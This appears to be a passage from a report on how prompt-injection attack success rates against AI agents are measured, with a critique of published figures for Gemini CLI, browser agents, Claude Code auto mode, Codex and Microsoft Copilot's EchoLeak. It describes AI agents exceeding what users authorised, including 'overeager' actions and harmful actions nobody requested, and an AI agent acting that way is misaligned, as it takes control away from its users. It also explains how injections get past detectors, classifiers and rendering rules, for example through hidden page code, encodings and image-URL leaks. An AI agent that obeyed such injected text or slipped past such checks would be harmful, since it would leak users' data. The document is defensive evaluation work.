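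VeriGrey and the black-box attacker also pursued ten malicious goals against Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. VeriGrey achieved nine and the black-box attacker six. One of the three extra successes was the theft of private login keys. In the first two attempts, the agent accepted the injected instructions and tried to carry them out but failed, which would have looked like successful resistance from outside. Each failure revealed to VeriGrey a new command that the agent would try, and a later attempt succeeded.

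Neither attacker achieved the goal of making the computer download and run a program at regular intervals, so both would have scored zero in a black-box report. But Gemini CLI recognised and ignored all of the black-box attacker's injections, whereas it often tried to comply with VeriGrey's. In one run it downloaded and ran the program and failed only to schedule it. Google would presumably want to know about that run, even though it counts as a failed attack.

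A weaker attacker can also make a defence look better than it is. On a subset of 31 AgentDojo tasks, Zhang and colleagues tried a defence that repeats the user's request after every tool call. The defence cut the black-box attacker's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but it cut VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A tester who saw only the black-box results would have concluded that the defence stops more than half of otherwise successful attacks.

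These experiments used older models, and newer ones may respond differently. The method also requires adding recording code to the agent, which is easy with open-source software and generally impossible with a closed product. Some closed products show users the agent's actions as it works, so an outsider can reconstruct part of the sequence by hand, though actions the product blocked internally may be missing.

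### Limits on access

Small samples are the most common weakness of outside tests. Wang and colleagues ran open-source browser agents 100 times for each pairing of a private page and an attacker's page, but ran Comet and Atlas only three times per pairing because someone had to operate them by hand. A product that leaks half the time has a one in eight chance of showing no leak in three runs. Even 20 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. Comet chose the attacker's listing in 60% of its 20 trials for *Voluntary Servitude*, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%.

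Testing by hand also limits how strong the attacks can be. Wang and colleagues used an automated method to improve their injections against the open-source agents, and in one pairing it raised the success rate from 42% to 84%. The method wasn't practical for Comet and Atlas, which are closed products, so they faced only the weaker, handwritten attacks.

A vendor may also suspend or ban the tester's account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends users who repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns them and finally bans them. An injection test can trigger such a system if the vendor links the planted attacks to the account whose agent keeps reading them. The tester then cannot complete the remaining runs, and opening another account could break the vendor's rules. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays researchers for reports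 of flaws, including ways to evade a ban (OpenAI, 2026).

Terms of service also constrain testing, because a test of one company's agent often involves another company's website or email service. For agents connected to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, OpenAI's programme requires testers to follow the terms of any third party involved. Wang and colleagues avoided sending test data to real services by using mostly synthetic pages that resembled Reddit, GitHub and other sites. Such pages make a test somewhat less realistic. For instance, Claude for Chrome blocks its agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks. An imitation bank on a researcher's own domain might not trigger the block, and the test would then overstate the danger.

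Researchers are also expected to tell vendors about a flaw before publishing it, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did. The delay protects users but also gives vendors time to change the product, so the published result may describe a version that nobody uses any more.

Bug bounties let outsiders test a product with the company's permission. OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, after the Washington tests. It covers injections that hijack an agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive data, and the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The 2025 email attack on ChatGPT, which worked 50% of the time in testing, would only just have met that standard, and an attack that works 30% of the time would fail it, however harmful. Bounty reports also leave out most failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate from them.

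## Safeguards that act before the model reads the content

Three layers handle outside content before the model acts on it: content conversion, the system prompt and the injection detector. Someone who controls the harness, unlike an outside tester, can measure each layer's effect by switching it off, rerunning the same attacks and comparing the attack success rates with and without it.

### What the conversion lets through

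A web page can reach the model as a screenshot, extracted text or a cleaned copy of the page's code, and each version includes different parts of the page. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes ten places where an attacker can put an injection in a page. Five are in code that the browser doesn't display, such as comments and hidden form fields, and five are in visible text, such as paragraphs and table cells. An agent that reads the full code receives the content of all ten, but one that works only from screenshots doesn't receive the undisplayed code.

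The BrowseSafe paper cites earlier research in which slight changes to a page's pixels steered an agent that viewed the page as a screenshot. Those changes wouldn't affect an agent that reads only text. An instruction in an ordinary visible sentence is likely to survive any of these conversions, because removing visible text would also remove what the user asked about.

A product can also leave out parts of a page, as Firefox did with embedded pages in the University of Washington tests. An injection in an embedded advertisement would then never reach the model, no matter how easily the model follows injections.

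The conversion affects the measured rate by changing how many attacks reach the model. Suppose a tester plants an injection on each of 1,000 pages. The conversion removes 600 of the injections, and the agent never scrolls far enough to see another 200. The model reads the remaining 200 and follows 20. The attacker has succeeded on 2% of all the pages, but on 10% of the pages where the model read the injection.

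Anthropic reports browser figures only for attacks that reach the model. In November 2025, it left out attacks that a model never encountered. For its September 2026 test, it chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack, either in a screenshot or by reading the page.

A run in which the model never saw the injection doesn't show whether the model would have resisted it. Counting such runs would also make a model look safer because it reads less of each page. Runs that end early can mislead too. In INFUSE, a benchmark of whole jobs in a terminal, the lowest attack success rate was 3.2%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it came from runs that a spending limit had cut short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating that rate as evidence of robustness.

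The disadvantage is that the rate will be higher than in ordinary use, where agents never read many of the injections on the web. The rate also doesn't reflect the protection that the conversion provides. If the vendor in the invented example improved its page cleaning so that only 100 injections reached the model, the first rate would fall from 2% to about 1%, but the second would stay at 10%.

When Anthropic counts only the attacks a model encountered, each model may be tested on a slightly different set, because models browse differently. Its other method uses environments that guarantee an encounter, so every model faces the same attacks and the September comparison between models is better controlled.

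### Marking outside content as untrusted

Protective instructions in the system prompt do not remove the injection, so they work only if the model follows them. The harness can help by labelling each piece of outside content as untrusted.

In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues compared several such measures and two off-the-shelf safety classifiers on five models. They used 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, because a defence's benefit can be measured only where attacks would otherwise succeed.

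| Defence | What it does | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instructional hardening | Tells the model explicitly not to follow injected instructions | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Puts markers around outside content that name its source | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords outside content before the model reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Classifies content as safe or unsafe | 43.8% |
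| Llama Guard | Classifies content as safe or unsafe | 44.0% |

Instructional hardening was the most effective single defence in this comparison. It cut the rate by 68.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and left Qwen3-4B's rate at 1.4%. Paraphrasing was the least reliable of the prompt-level measures and slightly raised the rate for two of the models.

The effect of hardening on usefulness varied much more. Hardening raised the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed the user's task by 42.4 points and GPT-4o-mini's rate by 8.6 points, but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9. The gains probably came from agents no longer abandoning the user's task for the attacker's. Across the full benchmark, attacks had reduced Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's completion rate from 92.5% to 69.3%, so it had a lot to recover. Gemma's loss is harder to explain. The model may also have begun to ignore legitimate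 instructions in files, such as a program's installation steps, which a terminal agent often needs.

The 43.9-point reduction applies only to this difficult subset. The average attack success rate on the full benchmark was 19.6%, so it couldn't fall that far. Hardening might still remove about three-quarters of successful attacks there, as it did on the subset, but the experiment doesn't show that. Nobody rewrote the attacks to get around the new instructions, so an adaptive attacker like VeriGrey would probably succeed more often.

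Even a clear instruction in the system prompt can fail to stop an injection. The security company Reco tested a customer-records agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform by putting a fake internal note in a sales record. The system prompt told the model, a version of Claude Fable, to treat such fields as passive data and to flag any instructions in them. The model still followed the note and looked up another company's deals, which were unrelated to the user's request. This single case doesn't show how common such failures are.

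A finished product's harness has its own prompt, tools and way of presenting content, all of which can affect whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their research harness and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, keeping the model and task the same for each attack. Only 102 of the attacks (22.4%) worked again.

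That drop probably exaggerates the protection the two products gave. The researchers had run each attack once and selected the ones that worked, so some would have failed on a second try in any harness. Some agents also completed few of the users' tasks, and an agent that does so will often fail at the attacker's task too. GPT-4o-mini completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% across all its attacked runs in the research harness.

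The replay shows that a model's position in a benchmark may not carry over to a product. In the research harness, these attacks succeeded at fairly similar rates on GPT-4o-mini (46.5%) and Gemini 3 Flash Preview (53.0%). In Claude Code, 18.9% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini worked again, compared with 35.7% of those on Gemini.

### How an injection detector decides

An injection detector scores each piece of outside content on how likely it is to contain an injected instruction, and the product intervenes if the score passes a threshold.

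Some detectors are separate models that read the text, and others are probes. In machine learning, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe can require very little extra computation. However, a developer who only has an API can't add one, because it needs access to the model's internals. This kind of probe also can't keep the text away from the model it reads and can only raise an alarm before that model acts. Anthropic similarly describes its own "prompt injection probes" as inspecting tool results before the model acts on them and flagging anything that looks like an injected instruction.

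Any detector can miss attacks or raise false alarms, and moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Attack success rates reflect only missed attacks, so a detector that flagged every page would look perfect.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean pages and its errors are independent, an agent that reads 50 clean pages has about a 40% chance of at least one interruption. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an interruption is almost certain.

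### BrowseSafe and the test by Lasso

BrowseSafe is an open-source detector from Perplexity. Its developers mark every tool that could return untrusted content, such as those that fetch web pages, emails or calendar events. Whenever the agent uses one of these tools, BrowseSafe takes the raw content and discards any AI-written summaries or notes, since a summary might leave out the injection or already be influenced by it.

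BrowseSafe then splits long content into chunks and classifies them in parallel, while the agent's model plans its next step. If it finds an injection in any chunk, it blocks the whole document. The model receives a placeholder explaining that the product blocked the content, so it can change course and tell the user. The placeholder omits details of the attack, because the model might follow the injection while describing it, and an attacker could use the details to improve the next attempt.

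Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 sample pages to train and test the detector, modelling them on material from a browser agent with millions of users. Both the clean and the malicious pages contained harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields. Without these, a detector could score well by flagging any page with hidden code.

On the 3,680 test pages, BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the attacks (its recall), and 97.8% of the pages it flagged were malicious (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.904. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest F1 score of the general-purpose models, at 0.863, but took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than a second. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught slightly more attacks than BrowseSafe, at about 87%, but roughly a quarter of its flags were wrong. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller specialised detector, was rarely wrong when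 it flagged a page but caught only 22% of attacks.

The comparison favours BrowseSafe, which was trained on 11,039 pages from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training.

The 97.8% precision also depends on the mix of test pages, about half of which were malicious. If one page in 10,000 contained an injection in ordinary browsing, a million pages would include 100 attacks, and BrowseSafe would catch about 84 of them. With the 1% false-alarm rate that its developers aimed for, it would also flag about 10,000 clean pages, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. The published scores imply a rate closer to 1.7% on the test pages, which would lower that share further. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting a false-alarm rate of 5% or even 10% in products that handle interruptions well, because the detector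 would then catch many more attacks.

BrowseSafe handles new websites better than new types of attack or new placements in the page. Its F1 score was 0.935 on websites kept out of the training data, 0.863 on attack types it hadn't trained on, and 0.788 on unfamiliar placements. Detectors in general did worse on injections that blended into visible text than on those in hidden code. BrowseSafe doesn't cover images, so it offers little protection to an agent that relies on screenshots.

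The security company Lasso then tested BrowseSafe with malicious prompts disguised by simple encodings. Underhill (2026), in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, reports that the detector classified about 36% of these prompts as safe, more than twice the 15.9% it had missed on its own benchmark. BrowseSafe classifies the text without decoding it, but the agent's model may be able to decode it and follow the instruction.

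The 36% figure depends heavily on which encodings Lasso chose, because BrowseSafe consistently caught one of them and missed several others. Lasso also tested the detector rather than a complete agent. The model may not follow a prompt that the detector misses, so 36% isn't an attack success rate for Comet or any other product.

Even so, the result is a strong argument against using BrowseSafe alone. The detector rated many malicious prompts as safe with high confidence, and a modest change in the threshold wouldn't catch those. According to Underhill, Perplexity had implied in its messaging that BrowseSafe could work as a standalone defence. The paper more cautiously presents it as one component of a larger system, which might also check the agent's tool calls.

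A detector also has to suit the kind of attack. Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, the two classifiers in the INFUSE comparison, are built to recognise unsafe conversations. Most of the attacks in that test were instructions hidden in files and program output, and more than 40% still succeeded with either classifier in place.

### Claude's browser extension in November 2025

Anthropic's November 2025 tests of its Chrome extension are the clearest published example of what better detectors can add, though the figures are mainly of historical interest because the company has since replaced the models. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and three other models in the same three configurations, using an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work.

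| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |

The original safeguards lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. Each figure in the table comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so a difference that small could easily be chance. The drop of about three points for the two Sonnet models is probably too large to be chance. The improved safeguards reduced successful attacks by 80% to 86% on every model.

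With the improved safeguards, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 5.8 percentage points to 1.0, so the choice of model mattered much less in absolute terms. Haiku 4.5 with these safeguards was also much safer than Opus 4.5 without any, although a model-level benchmark would have ranked Opus well ahead.

Anthropic had improved the classifiers and the product's response to their alarms at the same time. The classifiers look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons or menus, and an alarm adjusts the model's behaviour. An attack could therefore succeed because the classifier missed it or because the model followed the injection despite the alarm. The published rates don't separate these two causes, so they can't show how much detection had improved.

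### Desktop tests in September 2026

Anthropic got very different results when it tested its newer models on computer use. Gray Swan's automated attacker, tuned on the same 14 scenarios, made 2,800 attempts per configuration.

| Model | Attempts, probes off | Attempts, probes on | Scenarios, probes off | Scenarios, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, thinking | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
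| Claude Opus 5, thinking | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5, no thinking | 3.57% | 3.29% | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5, thinking | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, thinking | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no thinking | 4.86% | 1.04% | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The probes made no measurable difference to Fable 5.1, but only two attacks had succeeded without them. A probe that catches half of all attacks would still miss both about a quarter of the time. The unchanged 0.07% rate shows that the model was already very hard to attack in these scenarios, and is weak evidence of how good the probes are.

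The effect of the surface is easier to see with Fable 5, because attacks on it succeeded often enough to measure. On the desktop, the probes reduced its attack success rate by 23%, from 2.50% to 1.93%, whereas in coding they stopped about three-quarters of the otherwise successful attacks on both Fable models. One possible reason is that a desktop agent sees the injection in a screenshot, where it may be harder to detect than in text.

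That can't be the whole explanation, because in the same desktop scenarios the probes removed 79% of the successful attacks on Sonnet 5 with thinking off, but only 35% with thinking on. The attacks that succeed against a model while it is reasoning may be subtler, and the probes also tend to miss subtler attacks. Whatever the cause, a detector's effect on one model and surface doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

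Small differences in the table may also be noise. Opus 5 without thinking failed in four scenarios with the probes off and in five with them on. Anthropic's figures probably come from separate runs, and the extra failure is more likely due to chance than to the probes helping the attacker.

The browser test from the same month doesn't show how much the probes contribute there, because Anthropic turned on the probes and an action check together, as parts of auto mode.

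## Safeguards that act after the model has decided

Action checks, confirmation steps and rules on display and network access can keep a product safe even after an injection has taken control of its model. If one of them stops the inbox agent from forwarding the user's messages, the attack still counts as a success on a model-level benchmark but as a failure in an end-to-end test. An attack can also fail on the benchmark and succeed in the end-to-end test, when the product leaks data just by displaying the model's answer.

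### How an action check judges a tool call

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an unusually well-documented action check in its auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, most tool calls don't go through this check. Claude Code automatically allows edits to files inside the user's project and tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches. It sends shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services to a classifier, a language model with written criteria for what to block. The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic wrote the post.

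The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injection in them can't reach the classifier directly. It also leaves out the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue that the user had already approved the action. In the inbox example, a check built this way would compare a request to summarise the inbox with a call that forwards messages to an outside address. It could block the call without reading the vendor's email.

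The classifier judges a call by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier assesses the script's contents, not just the harmless-looking command that starts it. It checks the action against more than twenty default block rules, such as rules against sending internal data outside or disabling logging, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user authorised. By default, it trusts only the code repository the user is working in. Customers can add their own servers and services, so two customers of the same product may have different attack success rates.

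The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no without reasoning and errs towards blocking. Any call it flags goes to a slower stage, which reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless calls, while the full process blocked 0.4%. Adding the slower stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted.

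Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports two more tests. In one, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic never had access to. The other test compared the classifier with human reviewers.

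| Dangerous actions tested | Share the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | 5.7% |
| Apollo's attacks, before the changes | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| 1,053 commands in the comparison with people | 11% |

The miss rate depends on the kind of action, though Anthropic also changed the classifier between tests. The 17% figure is the least precise, since it represents about nine misses and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. None of these figures is an attack success rate, because each test began with an action that was already dangerous, whereas a successful injection must first get the model to propose one.

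A miss rate per tool call also differs from a miss rate per run. After blocking a call, Claude Code tells the agent why and lets it look for a safer route. It stops the agent and escalates to the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier missed 5.7% of harmful calls and its errors were independent, an agent that tried three such calls would get at least one through about 16% of the time. Errors on similar calls probably aren't independent, so to measure the real rate, a tester has to let the agent keep trying after a block.

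In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. This weakness is worrying for injection defence because many of Gray Swan's benchmark scenarios use harmful actions that resemble the user's own task, and consent is probably hardest for an action check to rule out in those cases.

### Auto mode in the browser

Fable 5.1's results of 2.64% and 0% in the Claude Cowork harness come from a browser evaluation of four models in Anthropic's September 2026 system card. Professional testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic then reused them on newer models. Each model ran with thinking on and faced ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. A program checked whether each injection succeeded.

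| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Fable 5.1's 2.64% is 29 successes in 1,100 attempts. The fall to 0% probably overstates what a customer gains by switching on auto mode, because the product has no configuration without safeguards and the customer already has the injection probes.

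Also, although the test included 1,100 attempts, the evidence that auto mode helps Fable 5.1 comes from only ten scenarios. In the other 100, no attack worked even without safeguards. Even zero successes would not establish that the true success rate is zero. The results for Fable 5 are more informative because attacks worked in 18 scenarios without safeguards, and auto mode stopped all but one attempt.

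Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. The test is therefore weaker evidence of how auto mode performs against attacks that would do serious damage. In addition, no one adapted the attacks to get past the probes and the action check.

With auto mode on, three of the four models tied at 0%, so the product result doesn't distinguish between them. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did much better than the two Fable models, a difference that matters mainly to developers who build their own browser agents.

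The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios in an earlier version of the test, but only with auto mode on. Since a later model can't improve on 0%, only results without safeguards, or with a harder set of attacks, can show whether Opus 5.5 is more resistant to browser attacks than Opus 5.

A change to the default settings can change a customer's protection even when the model stays the same. In an October 22 update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Customers who had never opened the settings would then get the configuration with the 0% result.

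### Claude Code and Codex under the same attacks

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare its coding agent with OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. It had again developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

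| Model and agent | Actions run without review | Automatic review on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% for each |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0% for Claude is very little evidence about auto mode. An average of 0.09% over three models is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex's automatic review had many more attacks to stop, and it reduced the number that succeeded from 137 to 42, or by 69%. The test, which Anthropic commissioned for its own product, therefore gives better evidence for the value of Codex's safeguard than for that of auto mode, although Codex was still easier to attack. OpenAI had released a new version of its review mode by the time Anthropic published the figures.

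In August, the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that attacks against the same model and mode succeeded 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs tested the product against a fixed set of attacks, not against an attacker who designed one specifically for it.

### When the product asks the user

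A confirmation step makes attack success harder to measure because the outcome depends on a person. Suppose a product receives 100 injected emails and the model proposes the harmful action 20 times. The product asks the user first in 15 of those cases and acts without asking in the other 5. The attack success rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, depending on how many of the 15 requests the tester counts as successful attacks.

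| Tester's choice | Harmful requests approved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every request as a block | 0 of 15 | 5% |
| Simulate a user who declines two-thirds of harmful requests | 5 of 15 | 10% |
| Recruit people, who decline about 14% | 13 of 15 | 18% |
| Approve everything | 15 of 15 | 20% |

Counting a request for user approval as a block takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it assumes that the user never makes a mistake. The 0% result for the defended agent in LivePI relied on this assumption. The method measures whether the product asks at the right moments. A product that asks about everything also scores well, even if its users soon stop reading the requests.

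Testers can run thousands of cases with a simulated user, which is usually a program or a language model with instructions. But the tester in effect chooses the approval rate by writing the instructions. A language model told to look out for suspicious requests will probably be more careful on its hundredth request than a person in the middle of a project.

Recruiting people gives the most realistic results but costs much more. Participants also need ordinary work to do and many harmless requests, because someone who sees only one request in a security study is likely to examine it closely.

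In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier post on auto mode. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so even an attentive user might approve nearly all of them. The figures therefore don't show that users would approve harmful requests as often. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything it proposes.

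Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

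Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked by less than one percentage point.

The study also found signs of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they receive more requests. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. A confirmation step may therefore protect a user much less at the end of a long task than in a short test.

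People at their most careful would probably do somewhat better than these results suggest. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad decision. Someone about to change their company's production database has more reason to read the request. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous. An injection that asks for something close to the user's task would be harder to spot.

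Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less convincingly. Its safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and harmful actions counted whether or not an injection caused them.

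Many users also turn confirmation steps off. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests. An end-to-end tester who keeps the default settings and counts each permission request as a blocked attack would measure a protection that many users have removed.

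### Leaks through the displayed answer

A model's answer is text, which the product turns into a formatted page. If the text includes an image stored on another server, the product may request the image automatically as it displays the answer. The request contains the image's full address. If an injection has led the model to put private data into that address, the data reaches whoever runs the server without a click from the user. Willison (2025) explains that with an ordinary link, the data leaves when the user clicks. He had seen attacks of this general type in a dozen products by June 2025.

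Products can interrupt a leak through a link or image at two points. A rendering rule can remove links and images before the product displays the answer. A network rule limits the addresses the product can contact, so a request to an unknown server fails even if the image remains in the answer. Neither rule depends on detecting whether the model was following an injection.

EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how such protections can fail in a real product. Copilot could search a company's emails, files and Teams chats. An outsider without an account could send a single email that made Copilot leak some of that data, without the recipient clicking on anything. The security research group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by June 11. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, received a "Critical" severity rating, according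 to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes several safeguards in Copilot, including an injection detector, a rendering rule that redacted links from answers, and a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which a page may load content. A single email got past all of them.

No test of the model alone could have found this leak. The data's escape depended on Copilot's link redaction, automatic image loading and list of permitted addresses, none of which exist in a benchmark's basic harness. A benchmark might have shown that the model would follow an injected instruction and write private data into its answer, but that answer would be harmless in an application that didn't load outside images.

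Testing each safeguard separately could also have missed the problem. Even if a detector catches nearly all of its test emails and a redaction rule removes nearly all of its test links, a single attack may still get past both. To find out, a tester has to send the email to the real product, open the answer as a user would and see whether any data arrives at the receiving server. An automated test that only collects the answer's text would miss the last step. The tester may also need to repeat the check in the web, desktop and phone versions, since they may display the same answer differently.

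Rendering and network rules also need to be tested differently from a model. A fixed rule generally treats the same content the same way every time, so a hundred identical attempts reveal little more than one, and it is more useful to try many formats and destinations. Suppose a rule blocks 19 of 20 formats. The average leak rate across formats is 5%, but an attacker who knows the remaining format can get past the rule every time. The vendor therefore needs to know which format got through, not just the average.

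Action checks, rendering rules and network rules can't stop an attack, even when they work perfectly, if the harm is in the wording of the answer, as with the manipulated recommendations in *Voluntary Servitude*.

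## When the product answers with a different model

A product's defences against injections run alongside safeguards with other purposes. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers to stop people from getting a model's help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. When one of these misuse classifiers flags a request, the product can use a fallback, where an older model answers instead of the one the user chose. If this happens during an injection test, the attacker faces the older model, but the result still counts towards the newer model's score.

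### What triggers a fallback

Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with safeguards that hand flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned these safeguards conservatively, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, adds that Fable 5 can be set to refuse flagged requests instead, and that users see a message when Opus 4.8 takes over. Fable 5.1 hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

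A fallback can occur even when the user doesn't ask about hacking. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the same outlet, describes the cybersecurity check on Opus 5. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which evaluates both the input and the output. The check covers everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. If a coding agent opens a file containing an injection about stealing passwords, the injection alone may therefore trigger the fallback. The average fallback rate of 5% of sessions is a poor guide to the rate during an attack.

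### Fable 5.1's coding results

In September 2026, Anthropic published results for an automated attacker from Gray Swan that made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With the injection probes off and thinking on, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, 9.70% on Fable 5, 2.68% on Opus 5 and 0.3% on the smaller Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 therefore appeared more than three times as easy to hijack as Opus 5.

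But Fable 5.1 had answered very few of the requests. Of those that received a valid response, Opus 4.8 answered 95%, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of these. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If a share f of requests falls back, the overall attack success rate is f times the older model's rate plus (1 − f) times the newer model's rate. Here, that gives:

0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0% = 9.28%

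The reported figure is 9.26%, and rounding in the 95% can account for the difference. Fable 5.1's score in this test almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. The fallback share was 99% for Fable 5, 57% for Opus 5 and zero for Sonnet 5, and Anthropic attributes nearly all of the gap between the Fable models and the other two to fallback.

Gray Swan also built a stronger attacker by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1. This time about 64% of requests fell back to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among these rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The success rate on the requests that fell back was therefore about 89% (56.87% divided by 0.64).

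Fable 5 did much worse against the stronger attacker, at 86.87%. Anthropic attributes the gap between the two Fable models almost entirely to fallback. That claim seems too strong, because some attacks also succeeded against Fable 5 itself, so improvements in the newer model may explain part of the gap.

The combined figure is still the relevant one for a customer who uses Fable 5.1 for similar coding work, because a password leaked through an injection does the same harm whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8 was answering. The figure is misleading only as a measure of Fable 5.1's own resistance.

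### Does Fable 5.1 resist injections better than Opus 4.8?

The difference between the two models in the first coding test is too large to be due to chance. If Fable 5.1 had been as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, about 36 attacks should have succeeded on its 369 requests. But the classifier determines which requests each model answers, and this selection could also produce the difference.

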